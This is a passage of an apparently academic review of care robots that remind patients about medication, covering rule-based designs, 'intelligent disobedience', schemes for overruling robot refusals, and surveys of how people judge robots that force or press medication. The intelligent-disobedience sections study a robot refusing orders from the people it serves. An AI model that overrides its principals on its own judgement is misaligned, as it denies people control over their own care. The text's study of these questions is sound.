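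| Painkiller, none | Keeps reminding | Reminds twice more, then logs | Reminds twice more, then logs | Reminds, then alerts |
| Painkiller, two | Keeps reminding | Reminds once more, then logs | Keeps reminding | Alerts at once |
| Blood-pressure drug, none | Reminds, then alerts | Reminds, then alerts | Reminds, then alerts | Alerts at once |
| Blood-pressure drug, two | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |
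| Insulin, none or two | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |

Ruth's situation is in the fourth row. She takes a blood-pressure drug and has missed two doses, so every version of the robot would alert the care worker as soon as it detected that she had not taken the next one. Changing the settings to favour autonomy would not prevent the alert, because the practitioner's verdicts supported it and the settings cannot override them. Ramanayake and Nallur asked two ethicists to rate the robots from 1 to 5. One gave both autonomy-favouring versions only 3 in this case, explaining that robots so strongly focused on autonomy should have gone against the expert.

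The version of the robot that favoured autonomy and avoided risk kept reminding a resident to take her painkiller, even though she kept refusing, because logging the missed dose carried more risk than its settings allowed. Someone who chose those settings to protect her from pressure would have exposed her to it instead.

The ethicists rated most of the robots' actions between 3 and 5. One ethicist gave the moderate version a 2, the lowest score, for repeatedly reminding the resident about the painkiller after two missed doses, but gave the risk-averse version a 3 for doing the same thing. Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to consider each robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted in character, which matters less to the resident than how well it treated her.

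The settings also apply to all medicines at once. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that no combination of settings would make the robot log a missed blood-pressure dose after a few reminders but alert the care worker at once about a missed painkiller. Ruth might want this because she has decided against the blood-pressure tablet, but a painkiller left in the tray could mean she is in too much pain to reach it. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that a different way of modelling character would solve this, and describe their simulation as deliberately simplified and not meant for real use.

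### When the robot refuses an order

Another line of research considers the reverse situation, in which a person gives an order and the robot refuses. Its central idea, intelligent disobedience, comes from the training of guide dogs, which learn to ignore unsafe commands, such as an order to cross the street when a car is running the red light.

Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, apply this to Mohammed, an imaginary resident with breathing problems and depression. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching a bag that may contain cigarettes, in a home that forbids smoking. Their design has five steps:

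1. Global objectives: the robot has lasting aims, such as protecting Mohammed's health.
2. Local objectives: it works out what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. Plan recognition: it works out how he means to do so. When he turns down chewing gum and insists on the bag, it infers that he wants to smoke.
4. Consistency check: it compares this plan with its lasting aims and finds a conflict.
5. Mediation: it refuses, gives a reason and offers something else, such as meditation or a talk with a nurse.

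Paster and colleagues criticise their own proposal, pointing out that the bag might contain only a phone and that Mohammed might choose smoking over health if he were free to decide. The framework also leaves designers to decide when the robot should disobey. The researchers propose to test the design with simulations and a game in which people play the resident and the robot.

The choice of lasting aims is especially important when someone orders the robot to medicate a patient. Suppose Ruth's daughter tells it to crush the evening tablet into her mother's yoghurt. If the robot's main aim is Ruth's health and its software rates the tablet as good for her, the order passes the consistency check and the robot obeys. The same design that denies Mohammed his cigarettes would then medicate Ruth in secret. To prevent this, the robot's lasting aims would have to include respecting a capable person's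 refusal.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that refuses an order must give its reasons, and that people should have the last word in at least some situations. To overrule the machine, the user must show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result.

In one scheme, a user can overrule a robot's refusal if the robot objects that the order is dangerous to the user, unethical, antisocial or illegal. A refusal stands if the task is impossible or would endanger other people, who have not agreed to the risk. If the robot refuses in order to protect itself or avoid wasted effort, the user can overrule it only in an emergency.

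The scheme works well when the person giving the order is also the person it affects. If the robot objects to Ruth's instruction to stop reminding her, she can insist, because the risk is her own. The scheme works less well when her daughter orders the robot to hide a tablet in Ruth's yoghurt. If the robot classifies the order as dangerous to someone else, its refusal stands. But if the tablet is safe, the objection would be that hiding it from Ruth is wrong and probably unlawful. The scheme then lets the daughter overrule the robot by accepting liability, even though that does not replace her mother's consent.

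The scheme is also unclear about dangerous requests from patients. Slavkovik and colleagues write that a person should have no power to insist if obeying would cause direct, serious harm to the user or anyone else, giving the robot guide dog as an example. But their summary lets users overrule refusals made for their own safety. Either statement could apply to a patient who asks for a second dose of a strong painkiller. For medicines, the first, stricter statement is better, because a patient's right to refuse treatment does not include a right to more of it.

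They describe several ways to build such a machine. The simplest is to give it a fixed list of orders that it always refuses. They consider this approach not very robust, and they are surely right about a household robot that faces thousands of different requests. But "give a dose that a capable patient has refused" is a good candidate for a fixed list, because the answer does not depend on how much the dose would help. If carers believed that the patient lacked capacity, they would need to make that decision themselves and not simply enter a password. Whether the public would approve of a nurse robot that disobeys is a separate question.

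### Whose judgement sets the scores

In the Andersons' system, the patient's only input is the refusal. Ethicists' verdicts determine how much harm justifies another attempt, and a doctor enters how much harm the missed dose would do. Ramanayake and Nallur add a practitioner's opinions and let the care home choose the robot's character, so the resident has little more say than the Andersons' patient.

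Anderson and Anderson have a reasonable answer to worries about whose ethics a robot should follow. They want machines to decide only where most ethicists agree on what is permissible, and think this is realistic because a robot works in a limited setting. They also argue that people favour themselves and those close to them, whereas a machine could be impartial. Sandra, who faces the same argument about pills at every dose, might welcome a robot that applies a rule without fatigue or anger.

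But agreement among ethicists about a procedure does not settle the values that go into it, and the doctor's entries can hide value judgements, as Watson's ranking of cancer treatments did. When the doctor enters "considerable" for the harm of a missed blood-pressure tablet, the word combines a medical estimate with a judgement about how much that harm matters. The doctor is well placed to estimate the harm, but Ruth should have a say in how much it matters.

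The entries also have a place for the harm of missing a dose but none for the harm of taking it. If the tablet's dizziness counts as "some" harm, the same level as missing the dose, the two harms cancel out on the illustrative scale used above, and the final gap falls from 2 to 0. There is then no case for pressing Ruth, even though the rule has not changed.

Agreeing on the settings with Ruth before the robot arrives would be a practical improvement. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, asked groups of older people, informal carers and formal carers to discuss conflicts over how a robot should be used. The participants favoured compromise, persuasion and negotiation, and thought agreements between users and robot providers could help resolve such conflicts. They also tended to think autonomy often came before other values. Ruth's agreement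 could state which medicines she wants the robot to press her about. She would need to be able to change it later, since she agreed to take the blood-pressure tablet before she knew it would make her dizzy.

### Wrong entries and informative refusals

Even a rule that works correctly can give a dangerous result if an entry is wrong. If the overseer types 40 hours instead of 4 for the urgent drug in the example, the gap on harm grows by only 0.1 an hour and takes ten hours to reach 1. The robot then first reminds the patient six hours after the harm is complete. If the overseer instead enters too short a time, the patient gets a needless reminder and the overseer a needless email. The dangerous error is harder to notice because the robot sends no messages during those ten hours. A pharmacist could check the entries against a list of standard values before the robot uses them.

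The robot also has to detect whether the patient has taken the medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur assume that their robot can do this with good accuracy. If it mistakes a missed dose for a taken one, it ends the cycle and reports nothing.

Even with correct entries, a robot can mishandle a refusal that contains information about the treatment. The most urgent explanation for a missed dose is that the patient is right and the dose is wrong. The Melbourne resident who said the tablets were not hers was giving the nurse evidence about the tablets. The Andersons' system would treat her refusal as a matter of autonomy, while its estimate of the harm from missing the dose kept rising. The better her reason for refusing, the more harmful the robot's advice would be. Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated resident cannot give a reason, because she can only postpone or acknowledge a reminder.

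Paster and colleagues come closer, because their robot tries to work out what a person wants before it responds. But it does this to interpret a request, and its guess about Mohammed's bag shows how easily it could be wrong. When a patient refuses a tablet, asking "Why don't you want it?" would usually be more reliable than inferring the reason from behaviour.

Conversational robots make this more practical. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) reports that ElliQ, a tabletop companion, can keep track of a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. A robot with these two functions could treat "it makes me dizzy" as a report of illness as well as a missed dose. A language model could sort such answers into a few categories, such as "forgot", "cannot swallow it", "side effect" and "wrong tablet", and fixed rules could determine the response to each.

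The division of labour matters because people can check the Andersons' thresholds with simple arithmetic but cannot predict how a language model will reply. Before relying on a model, a health service would need to test it on the ways patients actually refuse, such as saying "I'm not hungry" when they mean that the tablet makes them sick. If the model cannot reliably interpret what a patient says, the robot should pass on her exact words.

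The Andersons' order of responses would also have to change. They designed the email to the overseer as another way to counter a refusal, stronger than the reminder and sent after it. When a patient reports a side effect, the message to a clinician should come first. If Ruth has agreed to such reports, her robot should contact the nurse on the first evening she mentions the dizziness, even though missing a single tablet has done her almost no harm.

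## How people judge a robot that overrides a refusal

The Andersons used ethicists' judgments as the correct answers, but the patients who would live with such a robot may disagree. Several research teams have asked people who are not ethicists to judge a nurse or robot that does not accept a patient's refusal. Their answers measure only how legitimate people think this behavior is.

The most extensive work comes from Finland. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews in care homes, followed by four experiments in which a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient.

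### Thirty care-home residents

In 2017 and 2018 an anthropologist interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, of nine homes in southern Finland. The residents listened to a story in which a robot nurse medicates a patient by force. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened to him. Many became so absorbed in this loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who still managed most daily activities themselves felt more threatened than a few who needed a lot of care and supposed they would get used to anything.

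The interviewer also asked the residents how they would feel if a human nurse had done the same thing, and they disagreed. Some thought it would be worse, because a human would know that she was violating the patient's wishes. Many others said that a patient could at least ask a human for her reasons or for sympathy. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. An 83-year-old woman said of the robot, "I don't think it should've forced the medication. Because it wasn't necessary."

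All 30 residents heard the version in which the robot used force, which the researchers chose because they expected it to provoke strong reactions. The interviews therefore cannot show what residents would think of a robot that accepted the refusal, but the experiments compared the two responses.

### Four experiments on forced medication

The story takes place in a Finnish hospital in 2035. Lena, an experienced nurse or an advanced nursing robot, looks after a patient in involuntary treatment who refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told Lena that the patient must take it. Lena either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the order and respects the refusal.

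Each participant read one version and then rated, from 1 to 7, ten statements about Lena's conduct, such as whether it was morally right, necessary or inhumane. The researchers combined the ratings into one score, with higher scores meaning greater approval. Three of the experiments also varied another detail of the story.

| Setting and participants | Extra detail varied | How far the robot scored below the human when both used force | Effect size |
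|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo, 135 | None | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Online, 981 | Nurse is competent or incompetent | 0.58 (competent), 0.68 (incompetent) | 0.02 |
| Library in Helsinki, 267 | Patient lives or dies | 0.56 (lives), 0.70 (dies) | 0.03 |
| Online, 500 | Chief physician is human or AI | 1.44 as published, probably 0.72 | 0.06 |

Overriding a refusal lowered the robot's scores more than the human's. The effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in scores that this difference explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain. By this measure the effects were small to moderate, but they appeared in every experiment. When the robot and the human respected the refusal, their scores did not differ consistently.

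The published gap of 1.44 is probably the sum of two gaps, one for each kind of chief physician. If scores varied about as much as in the other experiments, the test statistic fits an average gap of 0.72, which is close to the other results.

The number of participants is also inconsistent. The abstract gives a total of 2,150 for the four experiments, but the samples in the results table add up to 1,883. The difference of 267 is exactly the size of the experiment in which the patient lives or dies, so the researchers may have counted that sample twice. Neither counting everyone they recruited (2,103) nor adding a further experiment from the appendix to the table's total (2,286) gives 2,150. The error does not affect the results, because each experiment has its own analysis.

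### Competence, a death and an automated doctor

The experiment on competence most directly tests the idea that a good enough robot would earn the right to insist. Some participants read that Lena worked with great precision and that colleagues praised her, while others read that she made constant mistakes. Good work raised the scores of both the human and the robot, but a competent robot that used force still scored clearly below a competent human who did so. Doubts about the robot's skill therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

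"Competence" in this story meant accurate work and a good reputation. Participants did not learn whether the robot could listen to the patient or explain its decision, two things some of the care-home residents had wanted from a nurse. People might judge a robot with those abilities more favorably.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that descriptions of character affect how people judge human nurses but not how they judge robots. This is too strong, because the effect of competence in their results did not differ significantly between nurses and robots. The results table also lists an effect size of 0.20 for competence, although the test statistic beside it implies about 0.08.

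Participants never preferred the robot to use force, but they preferred an incompetent human nurse to obey the doctor and use force, by 0.35 points. They preferred a competent human nurse to respect the refusal. The experiment in the appendix, with 403 people reached through Finnish student unions, found a similar reversal for a human nurse whom colleagues disliked.

In another experiment, the story continued to the next day, when the patient was either unchanged or dead from a sudden illness. The story did not link the death to the medicine or its absence. Participants still gave lower scores when the patient died, whichever decision the nurse had made. The robot that used force scored below the human whether or not the patient died.

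The last experiment replaced the human chief physician with an AI. The robot's disadvantage did not grow when no human was left in the chain of command. Participants judged disobedience more favorably when the order came from an AI, and they gave their highest scores to a robot that disobeyed an AI.

### What the participants read about the medicine

Participants also read that the medicine was not absolutely necessary for the patient's well-being. The human Lena knew this from experience, and the robot had this information in its database. The researchers wanted participants to understand that the drug would help but the patient could recover without it. The experiments therefore cannot show how people would judge a robot that forced a patient to take a life-saving drug.

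The law sometimes permits staff to medicate a patient against his will, but the story also left out whether this patient was capable of making the decision and what the law allowed in his case. Some readers may have pictured a confused man in danger, and others a sane man whom the hospital was bullying.

The wording also differed slightly between the two nurses. The human "decides" to use force, while the robot "calculates" that force is better, which may have made the robot seem colder. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the robot also "calculates" when it respects the refusal and was not rated lower for that. But the word may sound especially chilling when the robot calculates that it should hold a patient down.

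In the stories, respecting the patient's refusal always meant disobeying the doctor. The researchers infer that people prefer robots that can disobey orders on moral principle, but participants may have just wanted the patient left alone. A story in which the doctor tells the robot to accept the refusal, and the robot uses force anyway, would help distinguish these explanations.

Some summaries overstate the findings. The University of Helsinki's press release, *Can robots have morals?*, says that people accept human nurses who overrule a patient and force medication. The experiments show only that people objected less when a human did this than when a robot did. In all four experiments, participants rated forcing medication lower than respecting the refusal, averaged across human and robot nurses. The press release also suggests that medical AI needs human sensitivity and empathy before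 people will accept its decisions the way they accept a human's. This may be true, but none of the experiments compared an empathetic robot with a cold one.

### Insisting without force

*Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) adapted the Finnish story to a case much closer to Ruth's. Lena, again a nurse or a robot, visits Mrs M. at home, who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems. Mrs M. refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena tells her either that the medicine will benefit her health or that going without it will harm her. Lena then either respects the decision or replies that she does not accept it and that Mrs M. will have to take the medicine. The story ends there, without any physical force.

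The researchers recruited 841 people in Portugal and Brazil through social networks and acquaintances. They kept 524 after removing those who skipped more than half the questions or failed an attention check. Participants rated Lena from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
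| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants found it more acceptable for Lena to respect the refusal, but they thought she was more competent and trustworthy when she insisted. A designer who looked only at competence and trust would conclude from this study that a robot should insist.

Both advantages of insisting were small. The competence scale included the word "confident", which suits someone who insists. The advantage in trustworthiness appeared only when Lena had described the benefits of the medicine. When she had described the harm of going without it, participants trusted her equally whether or not she insisted. Perhaps insisting after a warning sounds more like a threat.

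Participants' ratings of the robot and the human did not differ significantly in acceptability, competence or trustworthiness. They rated the human slightly warmer, at 4.28 against 3.98. Unlike the Finnish participants, these participants did not judge the robot more harshly than the human for overriding the patient.

### Why the two teams found different things

Chance probably doesn't explain the missing penalty. Soares and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them a 90 percent probability of detecting an effect of about 0.02 in partial eta squared. The Finnish effects were at least roughly that large, so an equally strong penalty would probably have shown up in Portugal and Brazil, but the study could have missed a weaker one.

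The most obvious difference is that the Finnish robot used force and the Portuguese-speaking one used words. Mrs M. could still leave the medicine on the table after the robot finished talking, but the Finnish patient had no such choice. A machine that cannot detect fear or pain might also injure someone who resists.

The stories also differed in the patient's condition. The description of Mrs M. left little doubt that she could decide for herself, so participants had the same reason to object whether a nurse or a robot insisted. The Finnish patient was in involuntary treatment, and participants may have thought that force could sometimes be right there, but that only a human could judge when.

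The Portuguese-language story also differed in that both the human and the robot Lena followed medical instructions from an AI system. Participants who disliked AI deciding about treatment had reason to dislike both versions, which may have narrowed the gap in how they judged the two.

No experiment here compared force with words while keeping the patient and the source of the orders the same, so the reason for the disagreement remains an inference. That inference has some support from a survey by Vanderelst and Willems, the researchers who invited Robohub's readers to judge the case of Annie, the woman who refuses her medicine at home. In 2016 they wrote that if opinions varied widely, users might need to tune their robots substantially.

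In a study published in 2020, 223 online respondents in the United States considered eight illnesses that Annie would develop without her medicine, ranging from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. For each illness, they chose which of 12 actions the robot could permissibly take. Six mainly affected Annie's privacy, and the other six affected her autonomy.

Respondents' judgments depended heavily on what the robot did. They broadly accepted a robot that repeated its request, whatever the illness, and agreed that it should never physically restrain Annie. They were more willing to let the robot intrude on her privacy than on her autonomy.

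Respondents' judgments also depended on the severity of the illness. For the three most severe conditions, they agreed that the robot could record the refusal and inform a doctor or a trusted person. For the four mildest, they rejected most restrictions on Annie's freedom. They were most divided over limiting her freedom when the illness was severe, where a designer would most want guidance. Agreement exceeded 75 percent for only about half of the combinations of action and illness.

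Severe illnesses may affect Annie's capacity to make decisions as well as her health. Respondents who wanted the robot to act when she had acute schizophrenia may have been worried about harm or may have doubted that she could decide for herself, and the survey did not separate these reasons. The survey supports the distinction between words and force, but it had no human nurse for comparison, so it cannot show that people judge a robot more harshly than a nurse for using force.

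Physical contact on its own probably does not explain the Finnish result. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), health-care workers expected robots to perform less well at helping patients into bed than at delivering supplies or monitoring vital signs. But on ethical grounds they preferred robots that help people move about, which may well involve contact, to robots that monitor vital signs. None of these tasks involved a patient's refusal.

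People may also allow humans more freedom than robots in hard choices generally. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) describes research on an accident at sea caused by two drunk people. People judged a rescue robot badly if it saved those two and left one innocent victim to drown, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. If the same attitude applies in hospitals, a robot that uses force could lose approval even when its reasons are as good as a nurse's.

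### Who is responsible when the robot decides

The care-home residents were sure that the robot was not responsible for the forced medication. Two-thirds blamed the supervising doctor or the person who had programmed the robot. When they imagined a human nurse in the robot's place, about half held her responsible, though they still saw the doctor as highly responsible.

The experiment in Portugal and Brazil found a similar difference. Participants rated the human Lena's moral responsibility at 4.44 out of 7 and the robot's at 3.30, regardless of the decision. The effect size was 0.116, larger than that of any penalty for the robot in the Finnish experiments. Soares and colleagues suggest that people see a human as having free will and a robot as a machine with limited abilities.

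Approving of an act and assigning blame for it are separate judgements, so people can hold the robot less responsible for using force and yet, as in Finland, condemn its action more. Someone can think it dreadful that a hospital door crushed a patient's hand without blaming the door. Several residents also connected the two judgements, pointing out that a patient cannot question a robot's orders or see any human behind them. Force may seem worse when nobody in the room can answer for it.

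People may hold the robot less responsible without holding someone else responsible instead. The Portuguese-language questionnaire asked only about Lena. The residents named other people, but many were unsure who should ultimately be responsible. A health service cannot assume that patients will know whom to complain to.

### From approval to permission

Vanderelst and Willems want developers to use surveys to choose a care robot's rules, and they want the views of patients, families and professionals to count. They argue that ethical rules among humans also emerge from what a community accepts. A survey produces explicit rules that people can read, discuss and change, while a philosophical theory is often too vague to program and a learning system may be impossible to inspect.

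This is a good way to find out which robots people would tolerate. But concluding that a robot may do something because most people approve of it assumes that approval makes an action permissible. The results give reasons to doubt that assumption.

The version of Lena that insisted received an average acceptability rating of 4.54, above the midpoint of the scale. A developer who treated any score above 4 as permission would let a robot tell Mrs M., a capable woman, that she has to take her medicine. This would be false, because she has the right to refuse. The developer could require a higher score, but choosing that score would be a moral decision that the survey results could not settle.

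Approval also changed with facts that should not matter. Participants lowered their scores when the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, although Lena could not have known about the illness when she decided. They also preferred that an incompetent human nurse use force. If a patient is entitled to refuse, he does not lose that right because his nurse has a poor reputation.

The participants may have had good reasons for their judgements. Some may have taken the death as a sign that the medicine mattered more than Lena thought, or that it was dangerous. An incompetent nurse has less reason to trust her own view that the doctor is wrong. The Finnish patient was in involuntary treatment, so it was reasonable to ask whose judgement of his needs was more reliable. But these defences rely on reasons about the patient and the treatment, which a designer would have to assess directly.

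Survey respondents are deciding about somebody else's body. If they all approved of a robot that hid Ruth's tablet in her yoghurt, this would show that they disagreed with Ruth, but not that the robot was entitled to override her refusal.

Disapproval of a robot's involvement does not make the treatment wrong either. Suppose a patient lacks capacity and urgently needs an injection, and a doctor has lawfully decided that staff may restrain him. People might still hate the idea of a robot restraining him. That would be a good reason to send a human, because a frightened patient may struggle harder and trust his carers less afterwards.

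Survey findings matter more for decisions that carers and designers may rightly make, such as the robot's voice or the wording of a reminder. They can also show that a lawful practice would frighten people. But they are one consideration among several, and a patient who wants something different from the majority should usually be able to have it.

### What short stories leave out

Short written stories, or vignettes, suit this research because no ethics committee would let a robot force medicine on a volunteer, and because changing one detail at a time helps to show what caused a difference in judgement. Most participants in Portugal and Brazil found their story realistic. The Finnish team got its main result both in libraries and online, in Finnish and in English.

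People fill in the details a story leaves out in different ways, so participants who read the same story were judging different robots. Soares and colleagues showed the participants who had read about the robot six pictures and asked which came closest to the one they had imagined. About a quarter chose Nadine, the most human-like, and slightly more chose iCub, the next most human-like. Those who imagined a more human-like robot tended to rate it as more competent and its behaviour as more acceptable. Appearance may affect approval, or people who like robots may picture them as more human.

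Opinions may also change once people meet an actual robot. Large surveys have found widespread unease about robots in care, but studies of robots already in use have generally found positive attitudes. Vanderelst and Willems expect more agreement when respondents judge a specific robot in a specific setting. That seems likely, although people who agree to use a care robot may have liked the idea from the start.

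Vignettes also make the reader an onlooker. Only 11.5 percent of the participants in Portugal and Brazil had ever needed healthcare assistance, while 43.9 percent had provided it at home. Someone who remembers struggling to get a parent to take her tablets may judge Lena's firmness more kindly than the parent would. The care-home residents were closer to the patient's position, but they too were reacting to a story.

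Each participant in the experiments read one version and judged one episode. People who compared a human and a robot side by side might decide that both should follow the same rule, as Laakasuo and colleagues partly acknowledge. A home robot would also deal with the same patient day after day. Its first refusal to accept "no" might seem like concern, but after twenty refusals Mrs M. might want the robot removed from her home.

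The stories also gave the patient weak reasons for refusing or none at all. The Finnish patient was merely unwilling, and Mrs M. found her medicine unpleasant. If researchers gave the patient Ruth's reason, participants might no longer see the Lena who insisted as more competent.

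## When patients and carers defer to a robot

The people who judged Lena were reading about somebody else's medicine, whereas a patient at home has to respond to the robot herself, often alone. Suppose Ruth's robot announces at four o'clock that her afternoon tablet is due, but she remembers that it is due at five. If she takes it at four, an observer may conclude that she trusts the robot. That could mean that she thinks it competent, relies on it, or accepts its right to decide when she takes her tablets.

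### What a trust score can hide

A person can have one of these attitudes towards a robot without the others. Ruth may think that the robot keeps an excellent record and still check every packet, because a mistake could hurt her. Her neighbour may rely on a robot she thinks is mediocre because nobody else will remind her. A hospital patient may accept a machine's limit on his painkiller because his doctor set the limit, and still think the machine is badly made.

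Researchers often record all of this as "trust". *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics* (Müller, Islertas and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire that measures trust by people's willingness to follow a robot's advice, and a study that inferred it from how safe staff felt. *I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults* (Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues, 2023) argues against using compliance as a stand-in for trust. It treats trust as an attitude that makes compliance more likely, and measures the two separately. Separating them is an improvement, but neither measure covers whether people think the robot has a right to decide.

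Some of the usual questions about trust also don't suit robots. In *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, older adults filled in three established questionnaires before and after the wheeled robot Stretch did two household jobs. Items that describe a robot as sincere or moral did not match their ideas of what builds trust. A low score on such an item may show only that the respondent thinks a machine cannot be sincere.

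In *Older Adults' Perceptions of Supporting Factors of Trust*, older people who already had carers said that professional skills, personal traits and communication would help them trust a robot with tasks such as giving medicines. These are reasons to expect good care from a robot, but they don't give patients a reason to obey it.

### A robot that contradicts the user's memory

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) tested a disagreement like the one between Ruth and her robot. They analysed answers from 176 people recruited online, whose average age was 41. Each participant watched one of four videos, shown through the eyes of a fictional user coming home from a mindfulness class. The user asks Furhat, a talking robot head that manages the family's healthcare, to record the class. Furhat does so, then says that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication,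 but the user remembers the medication being due at 5 p.m.

In two of the videos, the robot was sociable. It greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and showed empathy. The researchers also varied how much the robot explained. When the user questioned the time, the robot either gave a detailed account based on its records or only repeated the time.

When participants then answered as if they were the user, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the time the user remembered, one would not take the medicine, and nine gave some other answer. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68 percent chose the robot's.

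The robot's explanation changed what participants thought had caused the conflict. Without it, half of them thought the user was the most likely cause, usually because of a faulty memory. That share fell to 22 percent when the robot explained itself, while the share who suspected that somebody else had changed the information rose from 5 to 35 percent. The explanation would naturally suggest a relative, because it mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account.

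Their choices changed less. With an explanation, 52 of 83 participants followed the robot, and without one, 61 of 83 did. Neither this difference nor the one between the sociable and unsociable robots was statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that neither feature measurably influenced the decision. But a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points, and participants' explanations were closely linked to their choices.

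| Most likely cause, according to the participant | Participants | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| A clock change, such as summer time | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| The robot or its settings | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

If these beliefs determined the choices, the shift in beliefs should have reduced the share of participants who chose the robot's time by about 15 percentage points, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The share fell by about ten, so the explanation may have had a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. However, participants chose a time before they gave their reasons, so some may have picked the robot's time and blamed the user's memory afterwards to justify it.

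### Following the robot without obeying it

Most participants deferred to the robot by trusting its statement over the user's memory. But the disagreement was about a fact, the time in the user's schedule, and people can trust a robot about a schedule without letting it make medical decisions. The participants treated the robot as having epistemic authority, and the study did not cover any other kind.

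A test of practical authority would need the robot to admit that the prescription said five o'clock but tell the user to take the tablet at four anyway, and would need to ask participants whether the user should comply. In the study, participants seem instead to have weighed evidence, since those who doubted the robot's information were much less likely to choose its time.

Participants also did not need unusual confidence in the robot to follow it. On a scale from 0 to 7, those who chose the robot's time rated its performance at 4.68 on average, and those who kept to the user's memory rated it at 4.25. The difference was not significant, so the ratings did not reliably predict who would follow the robot.

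Wang and colleagues see a tendency towards overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. This is hard to establish for the whole group, because participants learned nothing about how often the robot or the user made mistakes, and a stored schedule is usually more reliable than a person's memory for a time. The stronger evidence comes from the 28 people who followed the robot even though they blamed it or thought that someone had changed its information. But even they may have reasoned that an hour makes little difference with most tablets. The questionnaire also had no ready-made option for reading the label or ringing a pharmacist, which would have been the most sensible response.

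Patients might defer less than these viewers, who knew about the user's memory only from the video. A woman who has taken a tablet at five o'clock for six years has good reason to trust her memory, and she will feel the effects of a wrong dose. But someone who has begun to forget names may doubt herself more readily, and Wang and colleagues expect overtrust to increase as people come to depend on a robot at home. Their experiment cannot show which of these influences would be stronger.

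In a shared home, a patient who defers to the robot may be deferring to whoever last edited its schedule. If Ruth's daughter moved the evening tablet to the afternoon, Ruth would hear the new time from the robot and might conclude that her memory was failing. Wang and colleagues warn that a malicious member of the household could use a health robot in this way, and they call for better controls on who can change what. The robot should also tell Ruth who changed the time and when, or she may mistake her daughter's edit for her doctor's order.

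### After the robot makes a mistake

People might defer less to a robot after they have seen it fail. *Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022) staged such a failure for 17 people, with an average age of 73, in a Plymouth laboratory that looks like a living room. Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons had used, told them when to take a blue pill, which stood for a daytime supplement, and a red one, which stood for a night-time supplement. A warm version of the robot shook hands, spoke kindly and responded to facial expressions, while a cold version was aloof. In the staged error, Nao named the wrong pill and immediately corrected itself.

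Masala and Giorgi (2025), who both worked on the experiment, report in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* that participants liked the sociable behaviour, but the error significantly reduced their trust however warm the robot was. The experiment had 17 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit from warmth. Still, *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* reports a similar result for robots that do not look human.

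Masala and Giorgi describe the Plymouth task as high-stakes medication administration. They contrast it with the low-risk supplement advice that Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues studied, where trust remained stable. But both experiments used supplements, so the stakes cannot explain the different results. A more obvious explanation is that the Plymouth robot was set up to make a mistake and the advice robot was not.

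In the advice experiment, a person playing a dispenser gave older adults vitamins and other supplements and told them to ask Nao about these products. Nao gave every participant information about the products, and it also recommended to some of them a supplement that the dispenser had not supplied. Participants continued to trust the robot whether or not it made a recommendation, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow its recommendation.

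According to Masala and Giorgi, people who had received only information from the robot trusted it less for advice on medicines, while people who had heard it make a recommendation went on trusting it. They suggest that recommending something made the robot seem more of an expert. If so, a robot could gain influence over a patient's medicines by going beyond what a human had told it, even if it knew no more. This is still a guess about real treatment, because for ethical reasons the researchers did not let the robot recommend any prescription medicine.

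Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues also cite a study of children in hospital with type 1 diabetes, in which acceptance of a robot's advice was above 90 percent for blood glucose but lower for calculating insulin doses. The children's reluctance was reasonable, since a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm within hours.

Some older people may not trust a robot less after it makes a mistake. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports that nine residents of an independent living facility, with a median age of 83, watched a feeding robot make mistakes and their trust did not change significantly. Among ten adults with a median age of 26, trust fell and stayed low. A study of nine older people could miss a real fall in trust, so the result does not contradict the one from Plymouth. The older group also tended to judge the robot on things such as its cost and whether it was ethical. People who trust or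 distrust a robot for those reasons may learn little from its mistakes about when to check it.

### Advice in a simulated pharmacy

Customers may prefer a machine for reasons unrelated to its competence. In *Do you wanna dance?*, Hägglund, Andtfolk and colleagues (2024) asked six women in Finland, aged 29 to 37, to play a customer buying emergency contraceptive pills from the robot Furhat. Furhat asked about the hours since intercourse, allergies, illnesses and regular medicines, then presented suitable products and their side effects. It followed fixed rules and a script that the researchers had written with pharmacists. About two months earlier, the same women had acted out the purchase with a human pharmacist.

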